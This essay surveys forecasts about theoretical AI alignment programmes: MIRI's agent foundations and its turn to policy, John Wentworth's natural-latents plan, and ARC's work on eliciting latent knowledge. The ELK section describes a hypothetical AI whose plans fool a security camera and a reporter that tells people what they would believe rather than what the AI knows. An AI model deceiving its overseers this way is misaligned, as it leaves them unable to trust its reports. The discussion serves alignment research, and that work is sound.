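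Christiano had said there was at least a one-in-three chance that alignment could "just be solved on paper in advance". He believed that MIRI's estimate was much lower, and that this explained most of his disagreement with MIRI about whether people could align AI built with methods like today's. Shlegeris thought Christiano was probably right about the cause. *AN #80*, an issue of Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, reports that MIRI thought aligning AI of this kind was probably impossible. MIRI's hopes therefore depended on someone finding a different way to build AI.

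Few people outside MIRI shared that starting point. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, recorded in August 2019, Gleave, a doctoral student at Berkeley who worked on AI safety, gave about a 10% chance that the problem was as hard as MIRI suggested, meaning that any design not based on mathematical principles would be unsafe. He was estimating the chance that the theory is needed, while Dewey's 10% was the chance that it would help.

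### The project that failed in 2020

A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the new research had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Part of the reason was that they felt they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a search for new approaches with "better odds" of solving the problem, but did not estimate the odds for the earlier research.

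The failed project was separate from MIRI's work on agent foundations, which continued. MIRI named two pieces of that work as its most interesting public research of the year. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as depending on how one chooses to divide up the world. The other was infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Alex Appel's way of modelling a reasoner whose hypotheses may not include the truth.

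The failure of MIRI's 2017 research made it less likely that a theory of agents would have a suitable AI system to apply to, though it did not show that such a theory was unattainable. Soares had answered Dewey's doubts about applicability partly by hoping that better theory would lead people to build a different kind of AI, and the 2017 research was MIRI's own attempt to find one.

How much the project's failure lowers the chance of success depends on why it failed, which Soares did not know. He listed three possible causes: mistakes in how MIRI carried out the work, the difficulty of the domain, and flaws in the underlying theory. Another team might succeed if MIRI's mistakes were the only cause, but would probably fail too if the domain is too difficult.

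An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an observer thinks it as likely as not that somebody could find a new foundation for AI in time. She also thinks that if it can be found, a single team will miss it 80% of the time, and that if it cannot, every team will fail. After one team fails, her credence that it can be found is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44,

so it has fallen only from 50% to 44%. If she had trusted the team so much that she expected it to miss a findable foundation only 20% of the time, her credence would fall to about 17%. People who thought highly of MIRI therefore had the most reason to lose hope when it failed, and nobody thought more highly of its research than its own leaders.

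MIRI wrote that its disappointment in one approach had not made it any less pessimistic about the alternatives, and that its next projects were unlikely to resemble those popular elsewhere. Soares and some others still had some hope for the theory behind the failed project. Several researchers tried to rescue it, some moved to other experiments, and some left.

Lack of money was not the problem, since MIRI had received enough support to skip its usual winter fundraiser. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, above its forecast of $6.8 million, mostly because it had moved staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. For 2021, it forecast spending between $6 million and $7.5 million.

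### Yudkowsky's forecasts in 2021 and 2022

Yudkowsky described the change in much starker terms in a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and did not see a way out through hard work alone. He thought people could only hope for a "miracle" and prepare to make use of it. He used the word to mean that some part of his picture of the world would turn out to be wrong in a helpful way. He thought research on interpreting neural networks was probably too little and too late, even if it led towards something important. He also thought a safe method of building AI would be useless if it took more than about two years longer than an unsafe one.

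The discussion provoked a long argument. Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, complained that MIRI had chosen research with very indirect effects on alignment, had kept to its framing while deep learning advanced rapidly, and now dismissed everyone else's work. He later apologised for his tone but maintained that the underlying issues were real. Another commenter thought that people were confusing how hard alignment is with how powerful current methods are. A third distinguished "impossible" from "doomed". Yudkowsky's pessimism was of the second kind, which is a forecast about people as well as mathematics because it includes the chance that nobody does the work well enough before AGI arrives.

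On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post proposing that MIRI adopt a strategy of "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that people should aim to improve the odds of survival anyway. The date let readers wonder whether he was joking, and he answered that question playfully in the post itself. He measured dignity in the logarithm of the odds of survival. Doubling a very small probability adds about one bit to the log odds, however small it was, so he could credit a project with a bit of dignity for doubling the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%", a joke that only works if the chance rounds to zero.

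Two months later he gave his reasons in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". He argued that people must align the first dangerously capable system on the first try, because they would not survive a failure and so could not learn from it. He also argued that methods that work on weak systems are likely to break on strong ones, and that training a system to behave well does not reliably give it good goals. But he thought that if a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that really work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. So he was quite optimistic that a useful theory exists, and almost all of his pessimism was about finding it in time.

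In July 2022 Soares reviewed other researchers' alignment plans and argued that most missed the hard part of the problem. He expected an AI's abilities to start working, at some point, far outside the situations it was trained on, but he did not expect its good behaviour to carry over in the same way. He thought most plans either did not address this or assumed it would not happen. If he was right, the growth of the alignment field since 2017 had improved the odds of success much less than one would expect from the number of new researchers.

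### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered "AGI Ruin" in June 2022 with a list of agreements and disagreements. He agreed that AI could well disempower humanity, and that few researchers were working effectively on the most important technical problems. But he thought Yudkowsky stated many of his conclusions with far more confidence than his arguments supported.

One disagreement was about learning from experiments. Christiano accepted that people might get only one try at aligning a system able to take over the world, but he thought they could learn something useful beforehand by studying similar failures in weaker systems. He also expected AI to speed up alignment research before it became that dangerous. Yudkowsky doubted that people could tell whether an AI's alignment research was any good. Christiano replied that in almost every area of research it is much easier to check an idea than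 to come up with it.

Christiano also questioned whether MIRI's lack of success showed that alignment was very hard. Yudkowsky's confidence that it was seemed to him to come largely from having worked on it without success. But society had spent very little effort on the problem, and Christiano thought MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He concluded that people mostly did not know how hard alignment was.

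This is a good objection to treating MIRI's failure as proof that alignment is nearly hopeless, and it fits Soares's uncertainty in 2020 about what had gone wrong. It gives less support to agent foundations. Much of Christiano's optimism came from experiments and help from AI systems, and a slow theoretical programme benefits from these only if AI can do the theory too. Uncertainty about alignment's difficulty also does not extend the time available to solve it.

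### "Very unlikely"

Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive in 2023, set out its new position in January 2024. In the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) called it "very unlikely" that the alignment field would make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI would now put policy and public communication ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Harlan Stewart, who revived MIRI's newsletter, wrote that MIRI had become "increasingly pessimistic" that humanity would solve alignment in time, and more hopeful about such an agreement.

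MIRI thought success very unlikely mainly because people seemed to understand vastly less about aligning smarter-than-human systems than the task would require. It said that researchers, including its own, had made little progress by that standard, and that most of the field seemed to be working on side issues or assuming the central difficulties away. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some staff more than they expected, which made it more plausible to them that developers could reach dangerous AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms.

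When MIRI began its work on agent foundations, it could plan on having decades, but its researchers later expected to have much less time. In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of them on when AGI would arrive, and the median answer was nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52, but a majority expected AGI in under ten.

MIRI wrote that the policy efforts in its new strategy seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. Until recently it had placed more hope in technical solutions, despite the lack of progress. It came to favor policy because its hopes for research had fallen and its hopes for politics had risen slightly from a low level.

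MIRI says that its hope declined, and there is no reason to doubt it, but these statements do not show by how much. Someone who gave MIRI a 3% chance in 2016 and the whole field a 3% chance in 2024 could have used Soares's "higher than 1%" the first time and Bourgon's "very unlikely" the second.

The 2024 forecast also covers every kind of alignment research. If agent foundations solved alignment in time, that would count as success for the field, so its chance of success can't be higher than the field's, but it could be any share of it. A forecaster who thinks the field is very unlikely to succeed, and gives it a 4% chance, might think that nearly all of the 4% comes from theory, because only theory addresses the hard part, or that almost none of it does, because theory is too slow.

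### Why MIRI wants a halt

MIRI's pessimism also depends on governments not stepping in. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, both its own and the field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments worked together to suspend frontier AI research. If H is such a halt and S is success at alignment before anyone builds dangerous AI, then

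P(S) = P(H) × P(S | H) + P(not H) × P(S | not H).

MIRI considers the chance of success without a halt, P(S | not H), very low. It also has only modest hopes of achieving a halt, so that possibility cannot add much to the total chance of success. A long-term theory would have its best chance if there were a halt, but MIRI has not published a figure for P(S | H).

A footnote to the January update suggests that MIRI's leaders were not very hopeful about that term. Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to find ways of enhancing human intelligence first, for example by running human minds on computers, and to leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. On their view, the main purpose of the halt would not be to give today's theorists time to finish their work. MIRI noted that its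 staff had different levels of hope about this.

### What happened to the agent-foundations team

MIRI kept its agent-foundations team at the same size through 2021 and 2022 without trying to expand it. In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that the team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. As AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". This is the closest MIRI has come to a forecast for agent foundations itself, though it gives no probability and concerns significant results, a much lower bar than a solution to alignment.

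MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, said that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. By then he had been out of a job for just over a month and had not yet found funding. The decision process, and then his search for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time that year.

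MIRI's finances suggest that this was a choice about priorities. From 2019 to 2023, it spent between $5.4 million (in 2022) and $7.7 million (in 2020) a year. It projected spending of $5.6 million for 2024 and expected to end that year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It planned to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025 as it hired for communications and AI governance research.

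One reader of the newsletter asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would stop supporting research that a pause would give people time to do. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations as a whole to keep supporting it themselves, though he personally thought it was good that the work existed. MIRI still funded some alignment research and expected to fund more. Another reader at first thought the split was a serious mistake, because theorists should be ready in case AI systems became able to speed up their work. After talking to the team, this reader decided that the team would do better in an organisation that believed in its work.

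Other groups took on part of the work. ALTER (2024) reported that its American sister project, which supports Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, had recently hired Appel and another researcher while MIRI was moving away from mathematical AI safety.

### Disagreement in and around MIRI

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the change of strategy and said so in the January 2024 update. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that its experience with agent foundations could help it produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards. Bensinger wrote in the comments that some people at MIRI were much more optimistic than Soares. Bensinger himself thought it very unlikely that humans would be able to control the first superintelligent systems.

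One commenter thought technical alignment could be solved within ten years, perhaps much sooner. The commenter counted only 10 to 20 people who had tried to develop original approaches, many of whom shared the same basic assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence of what others could do. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein dropped the assumption that it had to exist, and outsiders may see no sign of such progress until it suddenly arrives. The analogy is a reasonable argument against certainty, but it is less reassuring about timing, because the physicists did spend those decades and the median MIRI researcher expected to have slightly less than ten years.

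In 2011 Wei Dai, whose ideas about decision theory MIRI had built on, thought MIRI was overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly. Later he thought it was overconfident that alignment was so hard. He put the chance of doom from a failure of alignment at about 50%. This is much more hopeful than MIRI's view, though his figure covers any method that might work. He also put the chance of doom at about 50% even if alignment succeeded, where doom includes losing most of the future's potential value. Together these estimates leave roughly a 25% chance of a good outcome, and Dai thought the risk was more than enough to justify a pause.

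MIRI has not softened its position since. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is their forecast for superintelligence built with anything like current methods. When a potential donor asked what MIRI's earlier work had achieved, an employee gave a personal view in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025). The employee thought an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee called the agent-foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because it did a lot of good research and many of its ideas became basic to how people in AI discuss agency.

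## Theorists' forecasts of their own programmes

Around the time Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim", John Wentworth gave his own theoretical programme better than even odds of working in time. He has reported on its progress at the end of every year since, so readers can compare his forecasts with his results.

| End of | Wentworth's odds | What he was forecasting | His timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
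| 2021 | "Better than a 50/50 chance" | His plan works before AGI kills everyone | Median of 10–15 years to AGI |
| 2022 | Slightly more hopeful, no new number | The same | 20–30% on AGI in about five years, with the median later |
| 2023 | None for the plan | | None |
| 2024 | "Definitely below 50%" | "A good outcome" | About 10 years, or only 2–3 |
| 2025 | None | | None |

Wentworth had not published an update for 2026 by early December, but his last three all came out between 29 and 31 December.

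### Better than even odds

The first version of *The Plan* (2021) had two main steps. Researchers would first clear up their basic confusions about agency, such as how to tell whether a bacterium has goals or what a trained network is really pursuing. They would then build an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them, which Wentworth calls ambitious value learning. His odds were for the whole plan succeeding by the deadline, whereas Kosoy's "fairly optimistic" assessment did not include the deadline. Wentworth described his timeline as a gut estimate, based on how much AI had surprised him over the previous decade.

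Agent foundations had progressed slowly until then, especially at MIRI. Wentworth expected to go faster because he thought MIRI had been asking slightly the wrong questions. Its researchers mostly wanted to design an AI with certain desirable properties, while he wanted to understand agents of every kind, including bacteria, cats, markets and neural networks.

Wentworth used MIRI's work on "tiling agents", which build successors like themselves, to show how his approach differed. MIRI modelled such an agent as a logical system that proves things about the next logical system. Wentworth would have started from living things that reproduce. Adding small copying errors to a model of reproduction gives a model of evolution, which researchers can check against real evolution. He expected the more general theory to be easier to find, because biology, economics and machine learning offer so much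 data about existing agents. He also expected it to be more useful, because it would apply to more kinds of system.

This is a sensible reason to expect faster progress than MIRI's, but it doesn't show how much faster. Wentworth relied on a second forecast for that. Researchers did not yet know which questions to ask, but he expected that within about five years they would have a general roadmap and a set of tools, and progress would speed up. He called this a "crucial load-bearing" part of his view. He arrived at five years by eyeballing the current rate of progress and adding a gut feeling for how close researchers were to the right concepts.

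Wentworth described two ways it could happen. One was an efficient method for extracting all the natural abstractions from a trained network, which he compared to the arrival of the thermometer in the study of heat. Researchers could then measure whether a network has a concept of a tree, or of human values. The other was a set of theorems about what evolution and training tend to produce. For example, both tend to produce systems made of fairly separate modules, and nobody has a good mathematical account of why. He did not expect others to find either story obviously plausible, and he said his odds also allowed for other routes.

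His plan did not require a finished theory either. He would work on the foundations until AGI seemed only 18 to 24 months away, then build the best system he could with what people understood by then. He expected building it to take less than a year and added the remaining time as a safety margin. Some of his 50% must therefore have come from cases in which an incomplete theory is good enough, but he did not say how much.

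### The eight-year schedule

A year later, in the 2022 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth explained where the 50/50 odds had come from. His inside view, based on his gut sense of the rate of progress, was that the plan would take about eight years, with around three spent on the core concepts of agent foundations and five on the theory-practice gap. The two kinds of work would overlap, with more of the theory coming early. The 50/50 odds were his outside view, which allowed for planners' usual overconfidence and for unpleasant surprises.

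He expected crossing the gap to take longer than developing the theory, because he thought the first few crossings would be very hard. His example was the field-effect transistor. Once the first one worked, engineers could invent many related devices without much new theory.

Eight years from the end of 2021 is the end of 2029, two to seven years before Wentworth's median date for AGI. An overrun of a quarter would use up the shorter margin, and taking nearly twice as long as planned would use up the longer one. Overruns of that size are common in research, so odds not far above one half look reasonable if delay is the only danger. But the approach could also be wrong. If the chance of that were 30%, a number chosen only for illustration, Wentworth would have needed to be at least 71% confident of finishing on time with a correct approach to reach 50% overall, since 0.7 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5.

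Wentworth's outside view was also milder than Dewey's. Dewey compared HRAD with similar theories, while Wentworth made his own schedule more pessimistic without naming a group of comparable projects. If he had chosen MIRI's earlier work on agent foundations for comparison, he would have had to lower his odds much further.

After the first year, Wentworth felt that progress was on or slightly ahead of the eight-year schedule. He usually expects things to go worse than his gut suggests, so he became a little more optimistic. This is weak evidence for anyone else, because he relied on the same gut feeling to set the schedule and to judge progress against it, and he published the schedule only after the first year was over.

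By then Wentworth had also changed the plan's goal. He still hoped for ambitious value learning in the long run, but he no longer assumed that the first superhuman AI should aim at it. The other candidates were corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI lets people correct it, and an AI that does what its users mean. He now wanted to find out which of these goals an AI's own concepts could express most naturally.

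This flexibility makes sense for a researcher, but it makes the forecasts harder to compare. A plan that can succeed by reaching any of several goals is more likely to succeed than one that needs a particular goal, so accepting more goals could raise the odds without any progress in the research. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth wrote that he thinks of plans as possible paths and works on the obstacles that block many of them at once. He thought an obstacle on every path he could think of would probably also be on paths he had not thought of. His 50/50 is therefore better read as confidence in a line of research than as a forecast for a fixed series of steps.

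### The first missed milestone

In 2021, Wentworth hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, after which engineers would use them to interpret neural networks. This was his most specific forecast that year and the first to fail. In December 2022 he reported that it "basically didn't happen".

Wentworth and another researcher, Jeffery Andrade, had tried without success to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. People who watch it easily pick out stable and moving shapes, so a theory of abstraction ought to identify them too. He had more success with a small image-generating network, where he looked for abstractions only in a limited, local sense.

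This was partly because he spent less time on research than he had planned. He accepted almost every conference and workshop invitation in the first half of the year, which he came to regard as a mistake, and he also trained new alignment researchers. Even so, he thought the theory had advanced considerably faster than expected, while applying it had gone slightly slower. He noted that this pattern can mean a theory is losing touch with reality, but he thought the difference was still too small to worry about.

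### What natural latents guarantee

The theory's main advance came in 2023 with natural latents, the variables in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about two agents. The theorem's two conditions can be written as equations in which X₁ and X₂ are two parts of what people observe, such as two distant regions of a gas, and Λ is the natural latent.

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, the two parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
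- **Redundancy:** each part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f(X₁) = g(X₂) for some functions f and g.

For example, two copies of the same book might each have their own random stains. A reader can learn the text from either copy, and once she knows it, the stains on one copy don't help her guess the stains on the other. The text is a natural latent of the two copies.

To prove the theorem's guarantee about the second agent, suppose this agent explains the same observations with another variable, M, which also makes the two parts independent. Once M is known, f(X₁) and g(X₂) must be independent too, because one depends only on the first part and the other only on the second. But f(X₁) and g(X₂) are always equal, since both are Λ, and two independent quantities that are always equal cannot vary. So anyone who knows M can work out Λ, whatever else M contains. In the example, any explanation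 that accounts for everything the two copies have in common must include the text.

Conversely, any information that someone can work out from each part alone must be a function of the natural latent Λ. The 2025 version of *The Plan* explains that in a large physical system, information that travels far or lasts a long time has to be present in many places, so a natural latent contains all of it. In a box of gas, collisions between molecules quickly wipe out almost every detail of the starting state. Any observer, human or superintelligent, who is even slightly uncertain about that state can soon predict only what follows from the energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

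Not everything has a natural latent. Suppose two friends like the same films 90% of the time. Nothing that someone could work out for certain from either friend's opinion alone would fully explain why they agree. The exact conditions fail here, and in most real situations they hold only roughly. Wentworth's earlier mathematics handled such approximations badly. It also required infinitely large systems and a causal network as its model of the world. Natural latents need only some probabilistic model, and the results still roughly hold when the conditions do, which was real progress on a problem that had held up the theory.

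Even so, the theorem covers only part of what the plan needs. If a human concept and a network's concept are both natural latents of the same part of the world, each can be translated into the other. But the theorem does not show that the concepts people care about most are natural latents, or where in a network to look for them. Wentworth and Lorell also want to know what form a natural representation takes, how to derive laws that connect high-level variables, such as the gas laws, from the behaviour of the small parts, and how to fill in realistic local detail from the high-level summary alone.

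They understand even less about how training stores patterns from the world inside a network. They think they will probably need singular learning theory, which studies learning through the geometry of the set of possible solutions, or something like it. One reader objected that the standard version describes an ideal learner that compares every possible solution, while real training moves in small steps from its current solution. Step-by-step training would almost never find even a very good solution if it had a thousand parts that were useless until all were in place. The reader still thought the theory was a useful first picture.

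### The image editor

Once natural latents could handle approximation, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months from late 2023 trying to turn the theory into a product, an image editor. They planned to find natural latents inside an image-generating network and let users change them. If natural latents match human concepts, the edits should change things people recognise, and user feedback would help improve the theory.

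They deliberately tried the easiest and crudest method at every step, hoping that it might work or at least fail in an informative way. Neither happened, and at the end of 2024 Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake" that had taught them very little. They also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid simulation, where a good theory might make existing simulators obsolete, but got no notable results.

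A reader remembered that the small image experiment of 2022 had supposedly worked quite well. Wentworth replied that the two attempts had been about equally successful, but that he and Lorell had set a much higher standard the second time. For example, they wanted to move one person's head rather than just move something in a natural-looking way. The success he reported in 2022 was therefore more modest than it sounded, and his tools had apparently not improved much at this task between the two attempts.

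One failed application does not put the plan behind schedule, since Wentworth had allowed five years to cross the gap between theory and practice. When the same reader asked whether crossing it had been harder than he expected since 2022, he said it had been about as hard as he thought. The lack of useful feedback is more worrying, because the plan depended on the theorists learning from real applications where they were wrong, and by the end of its third year it had no application that worked.

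### Below 50 percent

At the end of 2024 Wentworth lowered his probability of a good outcome, mainly because he had largely given up hope that the alignment field would soon settle on shared questions and tools. He had no firm number, but put it "definitely below 50%".

In 2021 he had expected this change in the field within about five years. In 2022 he thought it was already becoming visible, because he, Christiano and Garrabrant had all arrived at roughly the same problem of how to identify the concepts a mind uses. Researchers who study the insides of networks seemed to be approaching it experimentally. He gave a 40% chance that the field would converge within one to two years on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

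The failure of the 40% forecast is weak evidence about Wentworth's judgement, since he thought it more likely than not that it would fail. The five-year forecast matters more, because the original odds depended on it, and he abandoned it after three years. How badly it failed depends partly on what counts as the work he had hoped for. Many researchers were trying to interpret neural networks, as he had hoped, but they mostly studied language models. He thought this was a mistake because text is already a human summary of the world, so a researcher who finds a link between the words "human" and "dog" inside a language model still has to work out how it relates to actual humans and dogs. Others answered that networks probably learn in much the same way whatever the data, and that the field was still working on more basic questions. If they are right, more of the field's work was helping Wentworth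 than he thought.

The 2021 figure is the chance that his plan works in time. The 2024 figure is the chance of a good outcome, which could also come from someone else's method or from ordinary training. In an earlier post, for example, he had given alignment by default roughly a 10% chance. If a successful plan would bring about a good outcome, the plan cannot be more likely to succeed than a good outcome is to happen, so his probability for the plan must have fallen from above one half to below it. The size of the fall is unknown, because his words are consistent with a drop from 51% to 49% or from 80% to 5%.

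Wentworth did not think the news was as bad as it sounded. He and Lorell already had results far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from two people. Earlier in 2024 they had estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. He thought working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive, so he considered another gain of that size plausible, though not easy. It would be especially plausible if they could start getting regular feedback from experiments.

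The shortfall is still large. Wentworth did not say which deadline he meant. If being on track meant finishing within the five years left in his original schedule, the remaining work would take 15 to 20 years at the 2024 pace. If it meant finishing within ten years, the work would take 30 to 40. In 2022 he had thought that seven years remained. Part of the difference is probably that he had expected more help from the rest of the field, and now assumed that he and Lorell would have to do more of the work themselves. The image editor was also meant to provide regular feedback that would make them faster, so its failure removed one of the most obvious ways to catch up.

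### Does progress match the schedule?

By the end of 2025 Wentworth had used four of his eight years. He expected to do more of the theory early, so most of the three years' worth of core concepts should have been finished by then. But he and Lorell described natural latents as arguably the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far, and they were still looking for the next one without knowing what it would look like. They did not give new odds.

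One reader of the 2025 update made the same complaint, that progress did not seem to match how close Wentworth had said he was. The reader thought the method was at fault and compared it to a mistake Francis Bacon saw in Aristotle's followers, who jumped from a few examples straight to the most general principles. To this reader, for instance, natural latents seemed to treat a particular tree and the general category "tree" as much the same kind of thing. The reader recommended studying individual words and observations in detail before generalising, but admitted to not having followed the research closely since the summer of 2024.

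A second reader went further and argued that asking for the formula for good concepts is like asking for the formula for a strong economy, because a great many separate ideas are involved. The reader guessed that thousands of people had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell had. The first reader strongly disagreed and ranked Wentworth among the best thinkers on alignment.

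The schedule depends heavily on who is right about this. If understanding concepts takes thousands of separate ideas, natural latents are a very small part of the theory, and three years was never a realistic estimate. Progress could speed up a lot, however, if a few central ideas are enough to explain most concepts and someone finds them. Wentworth reported in 2022 that most other problems in agent foundations had become far easier once he had a decent working definition of abstraction, which is some evidence for this second possibility. But the search for another starting point in 2025 suggests that the definition helped less than he had hoped.

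Outside opinions of the programme vary just as much. In 2023 a critic who had studied Wentworth's work credited him with good intuitions and a vision for solving the whole problem, but called his technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming". Another commentator, usually sceptical of agent foundations, thought natural abstraction was the theoretical approach most likely to work, because of experimental evidence that different neural networks come to represent the world in similar ways. That evidence makes the basic hypothesis more plausible, but it is much weaker evidence that two people can find a mathematical description of those shared representations before AGI arrives.

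### The last step

Even with a complete theory of abstraction, researchers would still have to find a good goal among an AI's concepts and make the AI pursue it. The first reader doubted that the AI would have the right concepts. Ideas such as love and humour may be natural for humans because of how human minds work, and an AI with a different kind of mind might have no use for them. It might still learn what people mean by them, but how people's values change as they think and learn also seems to depend on how human minds work.

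The second reader doubted that anyone could simply write in a new goal. People's values are spread across many habits, principles and feelings, not stored in one place. The reader imagined someone living comfortably alone on an island for 50 years, and asked whether a small change to the brain could make this person spend much of that time on one problem in number theory. To solve a hard problem, the person must be free to ask which questions are worth asking. It is difficult to see how anyone could keep that ability but remove the thought "why am I working on this?"

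A third commenter defended the idea, arguing that people can plan for goals they do not have nearly as well as for their own. This suggests that the ability to plan is largely separate from the goals it serves, at least for a short time, and a small change might make someone plan this way permanently. The second reader accepted the point for a task of about ten minutes but not for a lifetime. After several hours of thought, though, this reader had become somewhat more hopeful about pointing a mind at a well-defined research problem, provided that losing most of its effort was acceptable.

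If the last step works only for narrow problems, the plan could still be valuable, because people could use such an AI to help with the rest of alignment. But that would fall short of Wentworth's 2021 goal. An estimate of the full plan's chance of success has to include this step separately, and the pace of progress in the theory of natural latents gives little information about it.

### Which AI the theory has to beat

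At the end of 2024, Wentworth also gave two timelines, depending on whether reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, or their next generation, would lead to AI that could improve itself broadly without human help. His best guess was that they would not. In that case, he thought AGI would need one more advance as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and was perhaps ten years away. He also thought another AI winter, a period when interest and funding collapse, would then be likely within a year or so. If he was wrong, self-improving AI might be two or three years away.

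No such winter came in 2025 or 2026. Wentworth had expected one if the excitement about reasoning models was overblown, so its absence is evidence, though not proof, for the faster scenario. In that scenario, the self-improving systems would arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027, and by his own rule he should have stopped working on foundations and started building with what he had by mid-2026 at the latest.

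At the end of 2025 Wentworth and Lorell still planned to work mainly on foundations until very late. They agreed that short timelines would force people to hand over some alignment research to AI, but they expected human understanding to remain the main limit. Wentworth's reason, given in 2023, was that a client who doesn't understand the problem cannot tell an expert what to do or recognise a bad answer, and that a better expert helps only so much. If this is right, an unfinished theory could still improve the odds by making people better at judging the work that AI produces, though this is very different from the plan to which Wentworth gave better than even odds.

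The safety researcher Steven Byrnes is also preparing for a kind of AI that does not yet exist. In *My AGI safety research* (2026), he explains that he thinks human intelligence comes mainly from one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is both different from language models and more powerful. The main danger he works on has been the same since 2019. On this view, the deadline is when somebody builds AI that learns in a similar way. Better language models bring that date closer only if they help people find the algorithm, and a theory that explained language models perfectly might still not apply to that kind of AI.

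## How likely ARC's heuristic arguments are to work

Byrnes expects powerful AI to learn very differently from language models. Christiano expects AI to change less before it becomes superhuman than it did over the past ten years, so ARC is working on a theory of the neural networks that companies already train. People at ARC have given odds for parts of this work since 2021. David Matolcsi, a researcher who left ARC in January 2025, has given much lower odds.

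| Date | Forecaster | Odds | What the odds are for |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Christiano | "Perhaps" 50% | It is possible to solve ELK in the worst case |
| December 2021 | Christiano | 25% | Major progress on ELK within a year that changes ARC's picture of the problem |
| 2023–2025 | ARC's staff, according to Matolcsi | Usually 10–20% | ARC's ambitious plans succeed |
| 2025 | Matolcsi | About 0% | ARC's ambitious plans succeed |
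| Mid-2026 | Christiano | "Less than 50-50" | Explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it |
| Mid-2026 | Christiano | About 10% | ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete |

Christiano's 50% is the chance that one problem has a solution at all, while his 10% is the chance that ARC reaches a broader set of goals by a deadline. He could have given both estimates on the same day, so the lower one does not show that he lost confidence. None of the odds covers partial success, such as better tools for interpreting networks. Christiano and Matolcsi have both been more hopeful about that, but neither has given a probability for it.

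### What the 50% was for

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use an imaginary AI that guards a diamond to explain the problem. The AI predicts what a security camera will show after each of many possible plans and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. In some of these cases the diamond is safe, but in others a thief has taken it and the camera shows a fake. The AI must represent the theft somewhere, or it could not predict the video so well, but people see only the video.

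ARC wanted to train an extra part of the network, the "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The obvious method is to train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer, but two very different reporters would give the right answers in those cases. One translates what the network has worked out into human terms, and the other reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ when a plan fools the camera. If people make any mistakes in the training answers, the second reporter scores better because it makes the same mistakes.

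ARC looked for better methods through a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a network for which it would fail. The breaker does not have to show that such a network is likely. For example, the builder might favour simple reporters, because the imitator has to contain a whole model of a person. The breaker replies that this model stays the same size as the AI grows, while translation becomes more complicated, so the imitator may be simpler in a large enough network. The builder might also use AI assistants to teach people whatever the network has learned. The breaker replies that the network may learn things in training that people could learn through science only with far more computing power than the training used.

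A worst-case solution has to survive every such reply, which may be more than developers ever need in practice. The target is modest in another way, because the reporter only has to avoid clearly wrong answers to plain questions and can fail on borderline cases or on concepts that people do not have. Christiano and colleagues thought a solution would be major progress, but they would still have to combine it with several other unfinished ideas to get an aligned AI. So the chance that some method works on real systems could be higher than 50%, and the chance that ELK research solves alignment should be lower.

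They were optimistic because the problem had begun to look easier. They had first thought the hardest part would be finding any training objective that prefers the translator to the imitator. Several of their ideas then seemed to handle the simplest version of this, and nobody had found a counterexample that captured a fundamental obstacle. The three held different views, and only Christiano gave numbers. In the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the post announcing the work, one participant understood MIRI to be quite sceptical that a worst-case solution exists.

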